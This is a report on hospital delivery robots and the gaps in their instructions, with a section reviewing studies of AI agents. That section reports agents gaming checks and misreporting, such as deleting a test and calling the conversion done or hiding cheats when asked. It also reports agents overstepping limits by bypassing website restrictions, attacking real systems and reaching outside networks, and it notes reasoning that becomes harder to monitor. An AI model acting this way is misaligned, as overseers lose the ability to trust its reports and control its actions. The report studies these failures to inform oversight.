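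Interviewing nurses before a hospital adopts robots avoids choosing cases because they failed. In *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed 16 nurses in Singapore whose hospital had run small pilots but didn't yet use robots routinely. The nurses were cautiously optimistic. They worried about technical reliability, and also wanted robots to fit their workflows and have clear governance rules. They evidently expected both technical faults and specification gaps, but their expectations can't show which they would have encountered.

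### How far the term can stretch

In hindsight, almost any disappointment can look like a missing instruction. One could say that Moxi lacked an instruction to take the correct elevator, or that the Sønderborg robots lacked an instruction to make porters like them, but the term "specification gap" explains nothing if it covers these cases.

Under a stricter definition, a failure would count as a specification gap only if the robot followed the instructions it had, somebody can state the missing instruction in a sentence or two, and the robot or the hospital could have carried it out with the equipment and staff available at the time.

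Trondheim's override meets all three conditions, because HelpMate had waited for empty elevators more than a decade earlier. The TUG's announcements also meet them, since a hospital could have let each ward turn them down. So does the linen schedule, since staff could have called the robot when they were ready to load it. In Aabenraa, a light or message could have shown that a robot was queuing. In Odense, the robot could have alerted someone on the ward before it arrived.

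The TUG's failure to give way is more doubtful as a specification gap. "Let people go first" is easy to state, but a robot that always yields may never get through a crowded corridor. The Sønderborg safety stop counts as a gap only where a call for help would have ended the wait. The porters' sabotage and Moxi's wrong turns don't count. This leaves five clear gaps out of the original six, plus part of the safety stop.

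A hospital can also test the stricter version. If the problem was a missing instruction, adding that instruction and changing nothing else should fix it.

### Reviews and observations beyond the six deployments

Rasmussen and colleagues' 2024 review appears to support the importance of the workplace. Fourteen of its 40 studies describe staff who lacked knowledge, awareness or support, while only three mention frustration with outages and malfunctions. The researchers classified the seven barriers they identified by whether they involved individuals, the organisation or the technology. All seven involved at least two of these, and six involved the organisation.

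The review isn't fully independent evidence, because it includes studies of the Sønderborg and Trondheim robots. Those two are among its seven studies that describe difficulty fitting robots into existing routines, as is Kirschling's study of medicine deliveries, which this report has already used. The other four cover robots for surgery, pharmacy work and helping patients move, and hospital service robots more generally. In the pharmacy study, staff complained that they kept rearranging their routines around the robot's limitations. The same difficulty therefore does appear elsewhere, but the review adds four studies of it rather than seven.

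The review also doesn't sort problems into technical faults and specification gaps. Rasmussen and colleagues put the Trondheim elevator override under limitations of functionality and design, together with noisy robots and awkward touchscreens, so a count of the review's technological barriers can include a rule that worked exactly as its programmers intended. The review covers only studies of how users saw or experienced robots, found mainly through one database, and some of those users had never worked with a robot, so three mentions of malfunctions don't mean that robots rarely malfunctioned.

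One of its findings gives some support to the argument from incapacity. Usefulness was the most common factor that helped robots succeed, appearing in 19 studies, and four studies indicate that staff would tolerate inconvenience from a robot that was useful enough. Nurses may well complain about how a robot behaves around people mainly when it doesn't help them much. This fits the TUG, whose critics on the medical wards also thought it brought more trouble than benefit.

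Georgadarellis and colleagues studied nurses' work rather than a particular robot. Their observer spent 53 hours over 16 sessions in emergency, intensive care, surgical recovery and general units at a large teaching hospital in New England. The team identified 78 barriers to robots and other technology and grouped them into 20 themes. They conclude that success "depends less on technical capability" than on adapting to a complex workplace. The observer was a mechanical engineer, so this conclusion doesn't come only from people trained to look for social causes, although nursing researchers helped to analyse the notes.

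Only four of the 20 themes concern the technology itself, but the team used a framework with set headings for people, environment, tools and tasks, which almost guarantees that most themes won't be about tools. The researchers had also planned to study opportunities and current uses, but found so few robots to observe that they narrowed the study to barriers. Their results are therefore informed predictions about what would cause problems for a robot, rather than a record of problems that occurred.

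Technical faults were common there too. Equipment often broke or malfunctioned, and the Wi-Fi didn't reach the corners of the emergency department, which kept a cabinet of paper forms for when the computers were unavailable. Georgadarellis and colleagues also write that robots can't yet reliably sense interruptions and shifting priorities at the bedside. This is a limit on what robots can do, so even in their account, adapting to a workplace depends partly on the machine.

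The study's best parallel with the delivery robots is the emergency department's equipment cables. The department spent $23,000 on tethering them so that nurses wouldn't carry them off. After about 14 days, staff had cut many of the tethered cables with surgical shears. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their patient first, even at the expense of other nurses. Like the porters who switched off robots in Sønderborg, the staff who cut the cables solved an immediate problem but left a new one for their colleagues.

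## Whether more capable AI agents follow unstated norms

The staff who cut the tethered cables presumably knew they weren't supposed to, but did it because a patient came first. The TUG that interrupted a nurse's phone call had no information about phone calls. Current AI models are more like the staff than the TUG. Given a description of that ward, a model can usually work out that the robot should wait unless the delivery is urgent, even if nobody has written a rule about phones.

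If models also acted on such judgments, a hospital wouldn't need to foresee every case. But describing a norm when asked is easier than following it in the middle of a task with another goal. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well agents follow norms during tasks. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software or the physical world. Most of the tests involve software, so they provide only indirect evidence about delivery robots.

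### What a better model could do on a ward

Some of the failures in the six deployments look easy for a current model to avoid, but others would remain no matter how capable the robot was.

| Problem | What a capable model could probably do | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| TUG interrupted a phone call | Recognise the call and wait | How urgent the delivery and the call are |
| Trondheim robot took an occupied elevator | Let the nurse and her patient finish their ride | How long people waiting on other floors can wait |
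| Aabenraa staff reported queuing robots | Explain that the robot is only waiting | Very little |
| Odense robot knocked over a scooter | Keep clear of it, if the robot detects it | A sensor that picks up low objects |
| Sønderborg robots held up porters | Call for help, or pull into a side room | A wider corridor, or some benefit for the porters |

A model can supply common sense, but not facts that nobody has given it, such as how urgent a nurse's call is. It could ask her, but that would interrupt the call. Nobody has agreed to let a model decide for a hospital whether porters' time matters more than kitchen workers' time, either.

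Even where a model has all the facts, it has to use them. Let *k* be the share of occasions on which an agent would recognise the relevant norm if asked, and *a* the share of those on which it then follows the norm during a task. Ignoring lucky accidents, it behaves properly on a share

*k* × *a*

of occasions. If *k* is 95% and *a* is 70%, the agent behaves properly about two thirds of the time. Perfect knowledge would raise this only to 70%, whereas raising *a* to 95% would bring it to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a high score on a quiz about norms is weak evidence about conduct.

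### Robots run by language models

Two experiments from 2025 tested robots' knowledge and conduct separately. For *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark, which uses real scenes and hospital injury reports to test whether models can judge which robot behaviour is acceptable. The best result, 84.3% agreement with the desired answers, came from a model using a list of rules generated by an AI system. This worked better than using rules written by people or no rules.

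In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner to deliver butter in an office. One task was to notice that the person who wanted the butter had moved, and ask where they were. Another was to wait for the person to confirm taking the butter before driving away. Both tasks resemble the hospital handovers that failed, when a TUG left after ten minutes and Hubot arrived at an empty ward. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. The models struggled most with multi-step route planning and social understanding.

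The benchmarks cover different situations, so the gap between 84% and 40% doesn't measure the difference between knowing norms and acting on them. Part of the low score on Butter-Bench also reflects poor navigation, which was a problem for Moxi too and has little to do with norms. The models in both experiments are more than a year old, a long time in this field, and the newest ones could well score much higher on Butter-Bench. But a better memory for social rules doesn't guarantee that a robot will follow them, for example by waiting at the door.

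### Tasks that an agent can pass by cheating

Tests of software agents have concentrated on reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In the terms used for the mug robot, the checks are the design specification and the intent is the ideal specification. An agent that reward hacks has found a specification gap and used it, whereas a TUG could only run into one by accident.

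Cheating is hard to count because human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes. Efroni's benchmark therefore plants detectable shortcuts in ordinary programming tasks, so a program can record each time an agent takes one. It also varies how much the agent's instructions reveal about the shortcuts, to test whether a warning reduces the use of shortcuts it doesn't mention. Listing exceptions for an elevator raises the same difficulty, since the list may not help with cases it leaves out.

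The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. It measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

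One scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) resembles something that could happen in a hospital storeroom. An agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This left the other team in the same position as the mail carrier in Odense.

The models' cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so giving a capable model a goal doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the rate can't depend only on which company made a model. The ranking also doesn't suggest that agents cheat more as they get better at their work, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available.

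Even the lowest rate would matter in a busy hospital. UCSF's TUGs made more than 157,000 trips in a year. If agents running such a fleet misbehaved on 0.8% of trips, they would do so over 1,200 times a year, or three or four times a day. The true figure would probably be lower, because Gray Swan's scenarios presumably contain more temptations than hospital deliveries do. But a robot can also break norms without cheating, for example by talking while someone nearby is on the phone.

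### Agents that state a rule and then break it

The UK's AI Security Institute studied agents that had explicit rules. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity exercises and counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit it when asked. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some.

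Some agents broke rules they had recognised. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable.

These cases don't fit neatly into the test for sorting hospital robot failures. The test counts them as technical faults because the model didn't do what it was told. But the model was evidently able to comply, unlike a Moxi that can't find the right elevator. One explanation is that training gave the model conflicting instructions. If training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, that reward competed with the rule against a shortcut. The failure would then partly be a gap in the instructions, because nobody made clear enough which instruction took priority. According to ifeng, the institute cautions that cheating doesn't imply an intention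 to deceive like a person's.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen suggest another reason for some failures, which is that the model misjudges what people want from it. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), examines long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models handled these moments better in real use than in tests. The gap was largest for models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for.

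Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a wrong purpose lowered it. Models can therefore follow a norm more reliably when they are told that it is what is being tested. This is encouraging in one way, because the failures come less from unwillingness than from misreading the situation. But people at work don't announce unstated norms, and a nurse on the phone won't stop to explain one.

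The result also suggests that test scores can make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI stands to benefit from that conclusion, and comparable decisions in real use are hard to find and judge. The result is still a good reason to look at what agents do outside tests.

### Learning from colleagues

Agents pick up conduct from each other, much as new porters do, but reprimands seem to have less effect on them.

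*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. That instruction came close to encouraging cheating, much as relying on a robot's log encourages a hospital to count a delivery that nobody could use.

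Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied it when it was labelled "accepted", but most also copied it when it was labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

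An agent that sees a cheat could learn how the trick works, and could also infer that the trick is normal in that setting. Because most agents copied even rejected cheats, learning the method probably accounts for much of the effect, and approval for the rest. People also learn tricks from colleagues. The porters in Aabenraa who pressed the emergency stop probably did not each think of it alone. But a porter who has just seen a colleague get into trouble for something usually waits a while before trying it.

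These experiments gave every agent a task with a usable shortcut, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in general. They are much better evidence of how cheating spreads, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. A hospital that used a team of agents to direct its robots might have to worry about cheating spreading among them, even if each agent had behaved well when tested alone.

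### Conduct outside tests

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software for people. Some came from a public collection, and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that did the study. An AI judge looked for two kinds of misconduct: overselling success, which meant reporting unfinished or failed work as done, and evading monitoring, which meant weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. Few users would think to forbid either, so both are good examples of breaking an unstated norm.

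One agent had to update a set of tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted. In other sessions, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it without saying so.

In the public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of monitor evasion and 1.8% a severe case of overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. This comparison is similar to the one between two kinds of ward in Mutlu and Forlizzi's study, but it is less informative because the agents may have differed. Zhang warns against comparing models because each worked on a different selection of sessions. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether Transluce's rates were lower because its staff gave better instructions, used better models or had easier work.

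Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal impact and considers these cases much less severe than a group of cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in the summer.

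A restriction on a website, like a locked door in a hospital, means that people need permission to go further, and it usually comes without an explanation. A TUG waits at a locked door because it has no other option, but Claude was able to get past the restriction, and nothing in its task seems to have made it clear enough that it still needed permission.

In the summer incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during exercises that they had been told were simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reports that when researchers edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still went ahead. This is probably the most serious example of a model recognising possible harm but not acting on that knowledge. But the model had been told to attack something as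 part of the exercise, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, and they never tried to hide what they had done.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from public forums. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, where an agent does more than anyone wanted, 17.2% as destructive actions, and only 6.0% as reward hacking. About four in five involved no damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% involved severe harm. The reports are unverified and, like the Reddit posts about Moxi, can't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that benchmarks that test for cheating miss overeagerness, the most common complaint.

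### Training on reasons and training on cases

If agents often know a norm without following it, developers could train them to follow it, but that training may not carry over to situations it didn't include.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving correctly in dilemmas that closely resembled the test, but the rate fell only to 15%.

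They then changed the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons for behaving correctly. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much material.

Training on a set of examples that did not resemble the test reduced misconduct as much as training on 28 times as much material about dilemmas. In these examples, a person asks for advice because they could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The AI gives a thoughtful answer, but it faces no dilemma itself and takes no action. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of tests. The quality of the explanations was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misconduct rate was 19%.

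A likely reason is that examples of correct behaviour leave open which rule they illustrate. A robot shown a hundred cases of robots letting beds go first could learn that beds have priority, or that anything large does. Explaining that the person in the bed may be in danger rules out the second rule and also covers a patient on foot. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers first trained models on documents that discussed how an AI should behave and why, then gave them identical examples. Models trained on different documents could learn different values from the same examples.

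Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, was less optimistic seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. They report success with one approach on a particular set of tests, while Lindsey describes alignment training as a whole.

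*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more reason for hope. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten problems in AI models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But these problems have public benchmarks that an agent can practise against. No benchmark exists for the norms of a particular oncology ward, and writing one would require much the same fieldwork as writing better instructions.

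It is unclear how far any of this applies to deliveries. Blackmail is wrong in every hospital, but the right time to announce a linen delivery differs between two wards in the same building. A model that understands why interruptions are harmful has a good start but would still have to find out which wards' staff mind them most. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. The Gray Swan results therefore don't measure who has taught reasons best.

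### Where the comparison with hospital robots breaks down

The hospital cases apply best to AI agents before anything goes wrong. People who write instructions for an agent leave out burdens on outsiders, as they did for delivery robots. They also choose measures that count finished tasks and ignore the burdens those tasks place on other people. The deleted file and the unconverted test are both examples, and neither required an especially intelligent machine.

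The comparison works less well once an agent meets an obstacle. A delivery robot that can't proceed usually stands in the corridor, flashing its lights and asking people to move. This infuriated staff in Sønderborg, but it also meant that everyone could see the robot had failed. An agent may instead find another way to proceed. During UK AISI's tests, according to ifeng, a setup error made one exercise impossible to complete. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code to reach internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alarm but did no damage.

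Counting only failed deliveries can make a worse agent look better. Suppose something blocks a robot on 100 of 1,000 trips. If it stops every time, staff see 100 failures. If a more capable agent gets past 90 of those obstacles in ways that people would object to, such as using a door reserved for emergencies, staff see ten failures and a log of 990 deliveries. By the usual count, the more capable agent is ten times more reliable.

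In the hospitals, aides, nurses and porters found workarounds for rigid machines or got rid of them. A capable agent can find workarounds itself, which makes it more useful but also harder to predict. A nurse who cuts a cable does it for a patient she can see, and she has to face the colleague who needed the cable. An agent never meets the team its workaround affects, and it may be following only the wording of its task.

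The contrast is not absolute. Simple robots can also do harm that their logs don't record, as Hubot2 did with the mail carrier's scooter, and agents' workarounds can leave traces. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases that involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

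That depends on the records remaining informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The agent that deleted a test revealed this by mentioning the test in its reasoning. If it had left that out, someone would have had to compare the old tests with the new ones to notice the deletion.

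## Specifying and overseeing deployed agents

An agent that leaves few traces of what it did is hard to correct afterwards, which is a reason to write fuller instructions beforehand. But instructions can rarely cover every situation, a problem lawyers and economists know from contracts. In practice, hardly anybody can write a complete contract, which would settle what each side owes the other in every possible situation.

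### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the objectives people give to machines have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts do. People can't imagine every situation, describing more of them takes time, and some things that matter can't be measured. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. They call gaps in a machine's objective "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

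Its main example is a robot, similar to a delivery robot, that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A person on the same terms would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. Law and custom fill that gap in her contract, so she knows that if she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

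Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that programming a hospital delivery robot with the norms people rely on would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Nobody cares if the robot breaks a vase while delivering equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but the patients may care a great deal if they think the vase is sacred. They conjecture that machines, like people, will need a way to consult norms outside their instructions.

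Language models have made the consulting much easier since 2018. But the person with the boxes also has something to lose. A new porter who parks a trolley in front of emergency equipment gets told off and probably doesn't do it again. Telling off a TUG has no effect, and the engineer who programmed it may work in another city and never hear the complaint. Unless the hospital arranges for complaints to reach someone who can change the instructions, the same gap in them can remain for years.

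### Asking people who gain nothing from the robot

A hospital needs to hear from people like the porters in Sønderborg and the mail carrier in Odense, who didn't use the robots but lost time to them. Before buying anything, it could find such people cheaply by having someone push a cart along the planned route at the robot's speed during the busiest hour and write down who has to wait.

Cheon and Shin (2025), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, describe a more thorough version of this for street robots in Seoul. They spent a week in each of two districts, walking alongside delivery robots and interviewing people they met on the way. Pedestrians consistently had to give way. The robots rarely moved to avoid anyone, and instead sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request. In the more crowded district, commuters seldom looked down, so they often nearly collided with the knee-high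 robots. A survey of the robots' customers would probably not have revealed any of this.

The hospital should ask people whether they want the robot at all, and ask those who will lose time what would make up for it. Consultation can take a lot of staff time. If each of the 1,000 nurses in MultiCare's sessions spent an hour there, the sessions took 1,000 hours, more than the 660 hours that the Spokane robots would have saved in their first three and a half months under fairly generous assumptions. Those sessions covered much more than robots, though. A dozen interviews along one route would take a day or two of staff time and would probably uncover the worst conflicts.

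### Pilots with settings that staff can change

People can't foresee everything about a robot they have never worked with, so a hospital also needs to run pilots. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties to a contract sometimes leave terms open on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. A pilot can work the same way if the hospital treats the volume of announcements, the waiting limit and the delivery hours as provisional, and sets a date on which ward staff can change them.

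A hospital that signs a five-year lease and then finds that the robot blocks a corridor has little to bargain with. It would be better off if the original lease let it change the robot's settings or send the robot back, though the supplier will probably charge more for this.

Each kind of ward needs its own pilot, because a successful one on the post-natal ward in Mutlu and Forlizzi's study would have been a poor guide to the oncology ward. A pilot should also include some weeks without the maker's staff, as the Munich trial did, since their help can hide how much support work the robot needs.

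Short pilots miss occasional problems. If a problem turns up on one day in 20, a two-week pilot has a 49% chance of missing it. A month reduces this to 21%, and 60 days to 5%. But a hospital that piloted 20 wards in turn for two months each would need more than three years. It could start with its busiest ward and a fairly typical one, and accept that some of the others will have unexpected problems.

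### When to stop, ask or go on

Somebody at the hospital has to decide who goes first before anyone can write rules for a robot's behaviour. A short list of priorities might let emergency teams pass before everyone else, keep robots out of occupied elevators, and keep them out of the basement while porters are busiest. The drawback is partly political. A written rule in Sønderborg would have made either the porters' or the kitchen staff's time count for less at certain hours, though they could at least have argued about it.

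No list covers everything, so a robot or an AI agent also needs a rule for situations that the list leaves out. Let *p* be the chance that going on would be a mistake, *h* the harm if it is, and *q* the cost of interrupting someone to ask. The machine should ask when

*p* × *h* > *q*.

A robot that finds its usual corridor blocked might have a 2% chance of delaying someone by five minutes if it takes another route. The expected loss is a tenth of a minute, so the robot shouldn't take up two minutes of a nurse's time with a question. If the other route goes through a door reserved for emergencies, the chance may still be 2%, but the harm could be as bad as losing ten hours. The expected loss is then 12 minutes, so the robot should ask. If nobody answers, it should wait somewhere out of the way and alert whoever is responsible for it.

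The weak point is *p*, because the machine has to estimate it. Software agents have worked around restrictions that should have stopped them, so their own estimates aren't enough. For some actions, such as deleting other people's files or bypassing an access restriction, the instructions should require permission every time. This will produce many needless requests, and people who get too many may start approving them without reading them.

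Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss whether a willingness to ask could show that an advanced AI system has the right goals. Human correction interferes more with a system whose goals differ from people's, so such a system has more reason to avoid asking. Counting its questions wouldn't be a reliable test, because the system could choose to ask only when it expected people to agree. The idea is speculative and doesn't apply to a TUG, which has no strategy for avoiding correction. It is still a good reason to check which questions an agent didn't ask.

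### Whom a robot should ask for help

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBot robots had no arms and couldn't press elevator buttons, so researchers had to decide whom the robots should ask for help. For *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) surveyed 50 people, showing them maps with a robot, an elevator or kitchen, and possible helpers in offices.

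In 60% of answers about the elevator and 80% of those about making coffee, participants wanted the robot to look first for someone already there, who could help with little extra effort. Most would walk up to 15 metres to help. People were less willing if the robot had asked them recently or often. If they arrived to find that someone else could have helped, 47% would help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody else had been there.

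Rosenthal and Veloso used these answers to design a robot that waits at the elevator for a while and then looks for help in the offices. In simplified form, the expected cost of trying an office is

*d* + *a* × [*q* + *w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *f*] + (1 − *a*) × *f*,

where *d* is the cost of the robot's trip, *a* the chance that someone is in, *q* the cost of interrupting them, *w* the chance that they agree, *r* the cost of their walk to the elevator, and *f* the cost of having to try elsewhere. Suppose an interruption costs two minutes, 80% of people agree, and trying elsewhere costs 15 minutes. An office one minute away that is occupied half the time then costs 11.4 minutes. One that is three minutes from the robot and two from the elevator, but occupied 90% of the time, costs 10.4, so the robot should go further. In simulation and on a real robot, the method limited interruptions in offices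 and finished tasks faster than waiting indefinitely at the elevator.

The advice fits a hospital less well, because the person at the elevator may be moving a patient. *Somebody help me, please?!* (2018), a design framework for robots that need help, advises that in industrial settings they not ask people who are busy or carrying something. It also recommends against approaching children, older people or people with physical disabilities first in public places, since a robot can hardly tell whether they can help. On a busy ward, these rules would exclude nearly everyone. The robot would have to wait, or the software would have to send it only when idle staff were available, as in the Freiburg simulation.

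A robot could also learn who tends to help when asked. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, model how helpfulness in an office depends on both the person and the situation. They note that asking too often annoys people, while asking too rarely may leave the robot's tasks unfinished. In a hospital, a robot that learned only who was helpful would probably keep asking the same few nurses. A daily limit on requests to each person would prevent this, but some deliveries would take longer.

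### How a robot should ask

The wording of a robot's request for help also seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker. *Help Me Please* (Srinivasan and Takayama, 2016) tested requests based on politeness theory, mainly in an online survey. According to the summary in *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* (Alarifi, Silaghi and Rahil), positive politeness worked best, which means expressing friendliness or common ground rather than apologising for the imposition.

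Alarifi and colleagues then tested three ways for a small humanoid robot, secretly controlled by a researcher, to get help opening a door from 45 passers-by at a university in Florida. Eight of 15 people helped when it asked, "Can you open the door, please?", seven of 15 when it joked that they seemed taller than it was, and four of 15 when it said only that it couldn't reach the door. These differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.31), and the researchers tested each request on a different day.

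Of the people who walked past the robot without helping, 73% said they would have liked to know more about what it could do or would do next, compared with 32% of those who helped. People answered after deciding whether to help, so some of those who walked past may have been looking for an excuse. But a robot can easily explain what it needs. If it says "I need 30 seconds to turn around" instead of "My way is blocked", a porter learns more and has a reason to wait.

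### A local owner and remote helpers

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone needs the authority to decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report a standard result in economics that this authority should go to whoever makes the decisions not covered by the contract that most affect the joint outcome. In a hospital, that is probably someone who can both walk to the robot and change its settings, as someone could in Odense but not in Sønderborg.

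A named owner costs part of a salary and needs a deputy for nights and holidays. Staff may also be afraid to criticize the robots to their owner, as when an employee in Odense didn't dare tell Hansen that his robots kept stopping. Staff should also be able to complain to someone else, preferably someone who didn't choose the robot.

Robot makers also provide help. Aethon monitors its TUGs remotely, and Diligent kept engineers at MultiCare's hospitals. A remote helper can restart software or pick another route at any hour, but can't move a box and may not know why a bed is in the corridor.

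The number of robots per helper matters a great deal. If calls arrive at random, each takes an average of *m* minutes, and the helper is busy for a share *u* of the time, a simple queueing model gives an average wait of

*m* × *u* / (1 − *u*) minutes.

If 30 robots each need four minutes of help every three hours, one helper is busy two thirds of the time and a stuck robot waits about eight minutes. With 40 robots, the wait is 32 minutes. A supplier that adds a third more robots without hiring more helpers could therefore quadruple the time a stuck robot blocks a corridor before help arrives. A hospital should ask for a guaranteed response time, which will cost more because it means paying helpers to be idle some of the time.

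### Hidden helpers in Seoul

Support work is easy to underestimate when nobody sees it. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) draws on over 120 hours of fieldwork in the same two districts of Seoul. Employees of the operating companies, wearing ordinary clothes and masks, followed robots that seemed to travel alone. In the morning, they drove the robots by remote control to their waiting places. During deliveries, they adjusted routes and dealt with faults. They were supposed to stay out of customers' sight, so they hid in nearby buildings and came out only when someone had trouble collecting an order.

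Motorbike couriers used to come in and pick up the food, but with the robots, shop workers had to carry it outside, load it, and keep checking a separate app. If an order didn't fit in one robot, they split it between several. A worker who was slow to open the lid got repeated alerts and then a phone call. One worker, alone at the counter, couldn't keep up.

A robot saves no labour if an operator follows only that robot, because the operator could carry the order instead, but it may save some if one operator watches five robots. The Seoul projects were also state-supported trials, so extra staff may have been a temporary precaution. But a customer who saw only the robot could not have known how much work it replaced.

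Hospitals can guard against this by asking suppliers to report how many times people intervene, remotely or on site, per 100 trips. Some suppliers will call the figure a trade secret. A hospital could refuse to buy from them, or count the interventions itself during a pilot.

### An off switch that staff can use without blame

Porters in Aabenraa pressed the robots' emergency stop buttons to avoid waiting for an elevator. Punishing them might have made the problem harder to detect, since a porter can also lock a robot in a room. Giving staff an official way to make a robot wait would be more useful.

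The robot could have a pause button that sends it to the nearest free space for five minutes and offers a few reasons to choose from, such as "patient coming through" or "blocking my way". The hospital would promise not to use the records against anyone. If a corridor produced 20 pauses a week, the owner would know to change the route or the timetable.

People might press the pause button too often and leave the kitchen waiting, as the porters in Aabenraa did. The robot could display what it is carrying and who is waiting for it, so that the porter at least knows the effect of pausing it. A limit on the number of pauses would protect the kitchen better, but it would give porters a reason to lock robots in rooms again. The emergency stop should have no limit, because somebody may be in danger.

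### Records of workarounds and disuse

Accident reports and delivery counts would have missed most of the trouble in the hospitals. A few other records would have found it.

| What to record | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|
| Jobs that staff have taken back from the robot | Nurses at Good Samaritan carrying blood samples themselves |
| Escorts and rescues | Trips on which Moxi saved nobody a walk |
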